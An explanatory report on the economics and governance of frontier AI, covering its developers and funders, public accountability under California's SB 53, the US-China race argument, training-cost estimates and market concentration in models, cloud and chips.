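# Private investment in frontier AI, public accountability and the race between countries

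## Who builds frontier AI, who pays, and what public accountability means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software and carry out long tasks with little help. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States, with money from investors and larger technology firms. Because these models could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, governments have started to ask what the companies owe the public. Many American officials and lobbyists answer that strict rules would slow the country's AI industry and let China take the lead. Critics think this answer overstates the danger from abroad and serves the companies' interests.

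A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. That standard moves every few months, which makes it hard to write into law, so legislators tend to count the operations used in training instead. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold measures training computation rather than capability, a developer with a more efficient method could reach the frontier while staying under it.

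Compute is the processing that trains or runs an AI model, and the word also covers the chips that do it. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, which produces the model they release. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. A released model also needs compute every time somebody uses it. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between serving users and developing new models.

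### The companies, their backers and the state

As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed by Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired). Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of the five was using at the end of 2025, in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Where the compute comes from |
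|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent company |

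The ranges for the top two overlap so much that their order could easily be wrong. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of the two years before that. Google and Meta are especially hard to estimate because outsiders cannot see clearly how much of their hardware serves frontier research and how much serves other uses, such as choosing advertisements (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

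Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai have much less compute and revenue than the leading American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American owners. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

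The second group finances the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. They rent it from other cloud companies and from hyperscalers, which are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own very large data centres and rent out computing. Rent made up much of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Shareholders, venture funds and lenders finance both developers and hyperscalers in return for a claim on later income.

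These roles overlap. Google builds frontier systems while renting chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and SpaceX rents capacity to both of them. Cloud companies also sell access to Anthropic's models and keep a share of the revenue. Their share was about $360 million in 2025, according to a press report that Epoch AI cites. Frontier AI is not their only business, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the top developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

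Governments, the third group, regulate this industry, but they also buy from it and hope it will help them get ahead of other countries. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made "dominance" in a global race its primary goal (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). A government with that goal has a stake in the developers' success, which can conflict with its job of overseeing them. The US government also has few resources for oversight. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, less than one senior researcher can earn at a top AI company, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

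### What it means to answer to the public

In arguments about AI, "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, found the same vagueness in debates about the European Union and proposed a narrower definition that researchers could check against facts. *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2006) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens accepted a journalist, or even the general public, as a forum. A stricter definition is more useful for AI companies because a journalist cannot compel a company to answer. Under this definition, public accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a public body that can question it, judge it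 and impose consequences.

The relationship has four parts. The actor first gives information about what it did and why. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Next, the forum reaches a judgement, which may be favourable. Finally, there can be consequences for the actor, such as a fine, a veto, a reward or a ruined reputation. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition. Bovens kept them in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the journal version of the same work, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. A sanction need not follow every time, and the forum need not be the one to impose it. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, adds that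 the forum needs standards to judge by. This is difficult for frontier systems, because a regulator can hardly find a risk too high until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company releases a new model and posts a safety report on its website, as SB 53 requires. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and a large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the summary states that testers found little risk of the model helping anyone to build a biological weapon. A reader learns what the company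 concluded but cannot demand the test results or an explanation of why testing stopped when it did, or have the release reversed. The company has supplied information, but nobody has questioned or judged it. Bovens made the same point about the annual reports of public agencies, which lead to accountability only if a journalist or campaigner notices a problem and prompts a body such as a parliamentary committee to act.

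Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a statement that breaches the act or departs from its own safety framework, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. The state can therefore penalize false reports, but these provisions don't penalize a developer that reports accurately on an alarming model and follows a lax framework of its own design. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

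Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. A rule that a company must get permission before it releases a model is a form of control, which Bovens treats as the wider category. In practice, accountability also helps control conduct in advance, because people who expect hard questions later tend to take more care.

AI companies already answer to their shareholders, and that relationship can have all four parts: shareholders receive accounts, question managers, vote on directors and can sell their shares. But shareholders judge managers on whether they used the owners' money well. If three more months of testing would delay a profitable model, the shareholders bear the lost revenue, while much of the benefit of an avoided accident goes to people who own no shares. The same decision can therefore satisfy shareholders and fail the public, or the reverse. Anthropic is a public benefit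 corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but this does not by itself give any public body the right to question them.

Whether private companies owe the public this kind of account is debatable. Bovens extended public accountability to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public funds. A developer that does neither could fairly reply that it is an ordinary business that obeys the law and answers in court if it harms someone. The argument for asking more of it starts from the public interest in what it makes. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) notes that large technology firms supply many critical AI resources, although their internal governance ordinarily has no democratic authorisation. How much that matters depends on how much frontier systems affect people who neither bought them nor invested in them.

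It can also be hard to decide who is answerable when several companies are involved. Anthropic may train a model on Amazon's chips, Microsoft may sell access to it, and a customer may build it into a product that goes wrong. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. One remedy for public organisations is to hold the whole organisation answerable instead of looking for the guilty official. SB 53 similarly places its duties on the developer.

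### A race between companies and a race between countries

Ferguson describes two AI races that people often speak of as one. Roughly five companies (he allows that it may be two, or a dozen) are competing with each other, and the United States is competing with China.

Frontier AI companies compete for customers and capital. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few unencumbered firms racing for market share and investors' cash, and calls this a recipe for the worst outcomes. Chinese laboratories face this pressure too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway.

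The countries compete for military and economic power, and for influence over the rules that others will follow. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently hold a substantial lead in compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The race between countries is connected to the race between companies, since much of the American lead in compute consists of chips that private companies bought to compete with one another.

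Competition between companies and competition between countries still call for different policies. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, the position of the United States against China barely changes. If one American company delays a release by itself, it may lose customers to another American company, but the country loses little. A national law that binds every American developer need not favour any of them over the others, but all of them might lose time against Chinese developers. The concern that domestic competitors won't slow down is therefore a reason to have a common national rule, while the concern that China won't is a reason to avoid one.

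Companies facing regulation have often used the second argument. At a Senate hearing in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The example comes from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, which discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

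### The argument in five claims

The case that private investment and public accountability pull against each other is a chain, and evidence can bear on every link.

1. Frontier systems are very costly. Company accounts, chip prices and estimates of training costs can test this.
2. The cost leaves few builders. This predicts that few newcomers reach the frontier, and that those who do have a rich backer or a much cheaper method.
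3. Those builders depend on fast returns. The test is what happens to a developer's funding when a release slips or growth slows.
4. Rivalry punishes caution. Formal models can show when this should happen, and the record of delayed and hurried releases can show whether it does.
5. Governments therefore hesitate to regulate. Here the evidence is what officials did, the reasons they gave, and whether other reasons explain their conduct better.

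People who disagree about policy agree on parts of this argument. Karpf accepts that commercial rivalry is dangerous and concludes that the industry should not police itself. Amodei agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks competition can also spread good practice. He writes that when recruits tell other employers they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those employers become interested in it. Amodei heads Anthropic, so his account of its influence needs outside evidence.

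The fifth claim has at least one clear example. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order to set up voluntary federal review of advanced models before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which Ferguson describes as asking some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release. But such pressure doesn't always make governments hesitate. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, under the same pressure from abroad and with several of the leading developers inside its borders.

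Even if all five claims are true, they explain why governments hold back without showing that they should. The fourth is a standard reason for regulation, because a rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. The chain supports a case against oversight only if oversight would slow a country's developers enough for the country to lose the lead, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the oversight prevents.

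## Why a frontier system costs tens of billions of dollars

The argument's first claim, that frontier systems are very costly, is correct, but "tens of billions" fits only some of the costs. OpenAI and Anthropic each now spend that much on compute in a year, and one very large data centre costs that much to build. A single training run costs far less. At ordinary rental prices, the final run for the largest model of known size would cost between half a billion and a billion dollars. Most of the money goes on experiments, answering users' requests and capacity that developers order before they need it.

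### Scaling laws

Developers keep buying compute because more of it makes models better in a fairly predictable way. During training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong its guesses are. Researchers have found that the loss falls as training compute rises, roughly along a power law:

L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ

L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and a and b are constants that researchers work out from smaller training runs. Researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law. It lets a developer train a series of small models, fit a line to the results and estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying for it.

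Progress is expensive because the exponent b is small. Early studies of language models estimated it at around 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A developer that went from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for its last improvement must go to 10²⁷ to cut the loss by another 11%, and pay about ten times as much. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. Later versions of the law add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. That changes the numbers, but each equal proportional cut in the rest of the loss still takes the same multiple of compute.

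Compute rises this fast partly because a larger model also needs more text to learn from. The number of operations grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so doubling both takes about four times the compute.

A scaling law holds only for a given training method, and loss is only a rough guide to how useful a model is. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked other developers' improvements in method. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a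 year since 2020.

### What one training run costs

Anyone who knows roughly how many operations a run took can estimate its price:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (achieved FLOP per second per chip × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The formula uses the speed chips achieve in practice, which is below their theoretical maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴.

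The largest run of known size is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a run of that size would take about 350 million chip-hours, or almost five months on a cluster of 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $0.7 billion. The hourly price is uncertain, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00.

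| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (the threshold in California's SB 53) | 69 million | $0.10 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 347 million | $0.52 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 billion |
| 10²⁷ (a hypothetical larger run) | 694 million | $1.04 billion | $1.39 billion | $2.08 billion |

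Some newer models may belong in the bottom row, but their developers keep the figures to themselves.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it skipped the first step. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Mid-range values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour give about 190 million chip-hours and a cost of roughly $370 million.

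These sums depend heavily on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. If the chips in the Grok 4 example ran at 20% of their top speed instead of 40%, the cost would double. Chinese developers use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% of top speed for ordinary training on it, and much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Producing the attempts uses chips inefficiently, so each operation costs more.

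The formula gives the cost to a developer that rents its chips. A developer that owns its chips still has them after the run, so its cost is the value they lost during the run, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. By this method, the final run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million. Buying the hardware for it would have cost about $800 million, and a newcomer that can't rent chips would need the larger sum.

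### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that had each been among the ten most compute-intensive at release, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Extrapolating that growth from GPT-4's $40 million, they expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

With less than a month to go, the most expensive known training run has probably cost less than the forecast billion dollars. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. On the 2024 trend, it would have been about eighteen times the cost of GPT-4 by then. The forecast may have been more accurate than this suggests, because the chart includes only models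 whose training costs outsiders can estimate, and a developer could have spent over a billion dollars without announcing it.

Amodei had expected the milestone sooner, saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about half that in total on the final runs of all the models it released or announced in the year to March 2025.

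Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models. That conclusion has proved more accurate than the dollar figure, because spending outside the final training run has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, or about ninety times the 2023 total.

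### What the rest of the money buys

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. Denain and Wu found that final runs also took a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table combines their results with Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

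| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Compute for serving users | Staff and other costs | Final runs as a share of research and development compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | No estimate | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion | No estimate |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million | 22.6% |
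| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the shares in the last column cover twelve months of spending, while the other columns cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai.

The Chinese figures are the most reliable, since they come from prospectuses. OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, and those for the last quarter of that year were projections. Anthropic's come from press reports of its own projections, and they now look low. The company has since disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). With revenue of $4.6 billion, that means expenses of at least $12.6 billion, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $9.7 billion. Some of the gap may exist because Epoch AI started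 from a measure of losses that excludes depreciation.

Experiments take much of the research money. A final training run occupies a huge cluster for months, and a mistake in the method can waste the whole run, so developers first test their ideas at smaller scales. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast that Transformer quotes: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Developers also pay for runs that fail and for models they never release. They use existing models to produce synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, to train the next model.

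Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's ratio in 2024, measured in dollars, was about ten. The two ratios are not directly comparable, since a company's research budget also covers work on later models and other products. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, when jobs fail or wait for one another, so their share of the operations is smaller than their share of the bill. Even so, multiplying the cost of a final run by two or three would have given far too low an estimate of the cost of a model in 2024.

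Staff used to make up a larger share of the cost. For four earlier models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29% to 49% of the development cost, counting company shares as pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, almost six times its whole payroll of $1.7 billion, which included about $1.1 billion in shares, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

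The cost of serving users grows with sales, and customers help to pay for it, so one could reasonably leave it out of the cost of creating a frontier system. The remaining cost is still large. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of it went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If OpenAI still splits its compute about evenly between users and development, as it did in 2025, development alone will cost it around $25 billion in 2026.

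Anthropic's $40 billion annual rate is its latest quarter's spending multiplied by four. It will spend about $29 billion over the calendar year if the fourth quarter only matches the third. Both figures are in the tens of billions, and neither company was spending that much two years ago.

### Data centres and capacity ahead of need

Each developer needs data centres full of chips, which somebody has to pay for before they can earn anything. The industry measures these data centres by the electrical power they can use. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to run.

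Epoch AI's estimate is for a hypothetical facility that a hyperscaler owns, fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems and powers entirely from the grid at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The one gigawatt covers only the computing equipment. At the assumed price and average load, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year. That is a small part of what companies pay, although power can limit where and how fast they build.

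To compare the two kinds of cost, Epoch AI spreads the capital over the life of the equipment and adds a return for investors. The data centre then costs about $8.5 billion a year. This figure depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. The owner has to guess how long they will last when it sets its rental prices.

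The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts available at the end of 2025. At $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, building that much today would cost roughly $57 billion to $72 billion. OpenAI avoids paying this sum up front by renting, but the companies it rents from and their lenders have to provide the money.

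Renting still requires a developer to commit early. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs are largely fixed in the short run, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The paper compares the company to an airline that must pay for leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and its compute costs by 64%. In the third, revenue grew by 47% and compute costs by 77%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

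Ordering too little compute is also expensive. About $5 billion of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company now has about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. This is not an annual cost, and much of it is for equipment that has not arrived. Some agreements are also easier to leave than the airline comparison suggests. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice.

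Epoch AI describes plans to build on this scale that would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the developers' current profits, so the developers depend on outside finance.

### Why following costs less than leading

MiniMax's expenses for the first nine months of 2025 were $314 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The two companies are not closely comparable, because MiniMax has far fewer customers and weaker models, but a company that follows the frontier also has advantages over one trying to advance it.

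The leader has already paid to find out what works. Denain and Wu list several ways this knowledge spreads, including publications, rumours and close study of how a released model behaves. Just learning that something is possible can save a competitor from exploring dead ends. If final runs make up a tenth of the leader's research compute, a follower that could skip everything else would spend a tenth as much on compute. No follower can skip quite that much, because it still has to get the method working on its own chips and data.

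If followers save on experiments, final runs should be a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% when the training cost of its video models is excluded, although Denain and Wu consider this figure too low because they could not remove the research behind those models from the total. Estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, are not enough to determine how large the saving is.

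Waiting also makes the hardware cheaper. The trend Cottier and colleagues used implies that a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year, or 2.6 times as much after three years. A shortage can interrupt this long-run trend, as Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. In the scaling law, this means a lower a or a higher b. Leading developers tend to use the gain to build a stronger model, while a follower can use it to save money. Suppose a company wants to match the $0.7 billion run three years later, and better algorithms have cut the necessary computation to a third. With chips that provide 2.6 times as much computation per dollar, its final run would cost about $90 million.

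A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It then needs fewer examples from human experts, and less of the trial and error by which a model finds good solutions for itself. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused three of its competitors of distilling its Claude models. It said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot had collected fewer. The evidence that Z.ai did the same is much weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned that from AI-written text on the web.

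A frontier company is still expensive to copy. A follower with as many users as OpenAI would need a similar number of chips to serve them, and one that wanted to overtake OpenAI would have to pay for its own experiments. But the savings limit how long a leader can profit from any one model. Reviewing its 2025 research, Epoch AI concluded that new frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. A developer that wants to charge more than its imitators therefore has to offer something they can't yet match, such as a better model, which it has to start paying for while customers are still buying the current one.

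## Why high costs leave few companies, and what competition law can do

The argument's second claim is that costs this high leave few developers, because each needs a great many customers and a market has room for only so many. This is true at the frontier, where about five companies compete, each with a very rich owner or backer. But dozens of developers now sell AI models and prices have fallen steeply, so the claim is wrong about AI models in general. Concentration is highest in the supply of chips, where competition law can do least.

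### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

The cost of developing a model is fixed, so the developer pays the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. Most of the cost is also sunk, meaning that a company that gives up can't get the money back, since nobody will pay much for a failed experiment or last year's model. Chips are a partial exception because another company can use them. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of the two large data centres behind its own Grok models.

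A fixed cost favours whoever has the most users:

average cost per user = (development cost ÷ number of users) + cost of serving one user

Suppose development costs $10 billion a year and serving each user costs $20. A developer with 100 million users spends $120 on each of them, and a developer with a billion users spends $30. The larger one can charge $40 and make a profit of $10 billion. At that price, the smaller one loses $80 on every user.

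Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that, because of such advantages, the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several can. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.) Vipra and Korinek also pointed to economies of scope. One model can draft letters, check code and plan holidays, so a company doesn't need a separate model for each business it enters.

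Their conclusion assumed that serving users costs very little, which has become less true. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for.) If each user in the example cost $200 to serve instead of $20, the two developers would spend $300 and $210 per user. The larger developer would still have an advantage, but a proportionally much smaller one.

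A similar sum shows how many developers a market can support. If equal firms share the customers, each firm's income after serving them has to cover its development cost:

number of firms ≤ (customer spending × margin) ÷ development cost per firm

The margin is the share of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The figures below are invented, but $25 billion is close to what OpenAI may spend on development compute in 2026.

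| Customer spending per year | Margin | Development cost per firm | Firms the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 5 |
| $100 billion | 50% | $25 billion | 2 |
| $200 billion | 50% | $25 billion | 4 |
| $200 billion | 25% | $25 billion | 2 |

A growing market supports more firms only if development costs don't grow with it. In frontier AI they do, because a developer with more revenue can spend more on building a better model, and its rivals then have to match that spending. Price competition also reduces the number of developers the market can support, because cutting prices to win customers shrinks margins.

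Real markets can exceed these limits for years while investors cover the losses. Newcomers with enough money can also enter, though few other founders could have paid for what Elon Musk did with xAI. He founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 was among the three highest-ranked models, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a later version of the same study.

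### Scarce chips and the cloud partnerships

Even a newcomer with money may not get enough chips. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent them from the major cloud companies, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. One cloud company said in an internal document that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Supply tightened again in early 2026, when hourly rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI.

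Electricity is scarce too. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with less than two in 2008, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A company that already has sites and connections therefore has an advantage that a newcomer can't quickly buy. Korinek and Vipra argue that chips also help a company recruit, because researchers prefer employers with enough compute for frontier work.

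A developer can secure chips by taking a cloud company as an investor. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. FTC staff read the contracts, using the agency's power to demand information from companies it has not accused of anything.

In these deals, the cloud company generally buys a stake in the developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. According to press reports cited by the FTC, Anthropic's 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Amazon gets shares in Anthropic and much of its cash back as sales, so it risks less than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic gets chips, which some partnerships provide to developers at a discount.

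Depending on the deal, the cloud company also receives a share of the developer's revenue, a right to be consulted, advance notice of important decisions, or access to intellectual property and performance data. All three cloud companies build their own models too, and the FTC staff worried that they could learn from the developers they fund, make it expensive for those developers to leave, and keep scarce chips from others.

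The staff did not claim that any of this was unlawful, and they left the effect on competition for a fuller analysis. Two commissioners objected even to the list of worries. Ferguson (2025), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Ferguson still voted to publish the report because the public deserved to know how the deals worked.

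Chip makers have also invested in AI companies. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which buys computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links between about 9,700 organisations. It discusses loops in which money passes through several companies and back to the first. Such a loop can be ordinary trade between companies that need each other, or it can inflate their market values. It is often impossible to tell which from public documents, because they leave out private deals.

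The partnerships also create competition in AI chips, where it is badly needed. Amazon and Google design their own chips, and Anthropic trains models on them. At least one cloud company told FTC staff, or wrote in documents they obtained, that it valued its partnership partly because a major developer would otherwise train only on a competitor's chips.

### How concentrated each layer is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five companies of equal size score 5 × 20², or 2,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score.

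| Layer | What the figure measures | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Usage on one platform, July 2026 | 19% (one developer) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue, 2025 | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Supply, 2025 | About 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | Supply, 2025 | 86% (one company) | At least 7,400 | 1.4 or fewer |
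| Advanced chip packaging | Supply, 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Supply, 2025 | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

The shares and scores come from Akimitsu, except the score for AI chips, which is the square of 86. He concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on the layer where it is least needed. He is probably right about chips, but his figure for models is weak. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, so its customers are unusually willing to shop around. Chinese models drew about 66% of activity there in July 2026, although China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

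The frontier model market is probably much more concentrated by revenue than Akimitsu's HHI of 1,150 suggests. If those eight companies were the whole market, the HHI would be above 4,000 however OpenAI and Anthropic divided their share. Including Google, Meta and SpaceX would lower the HHI, but Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

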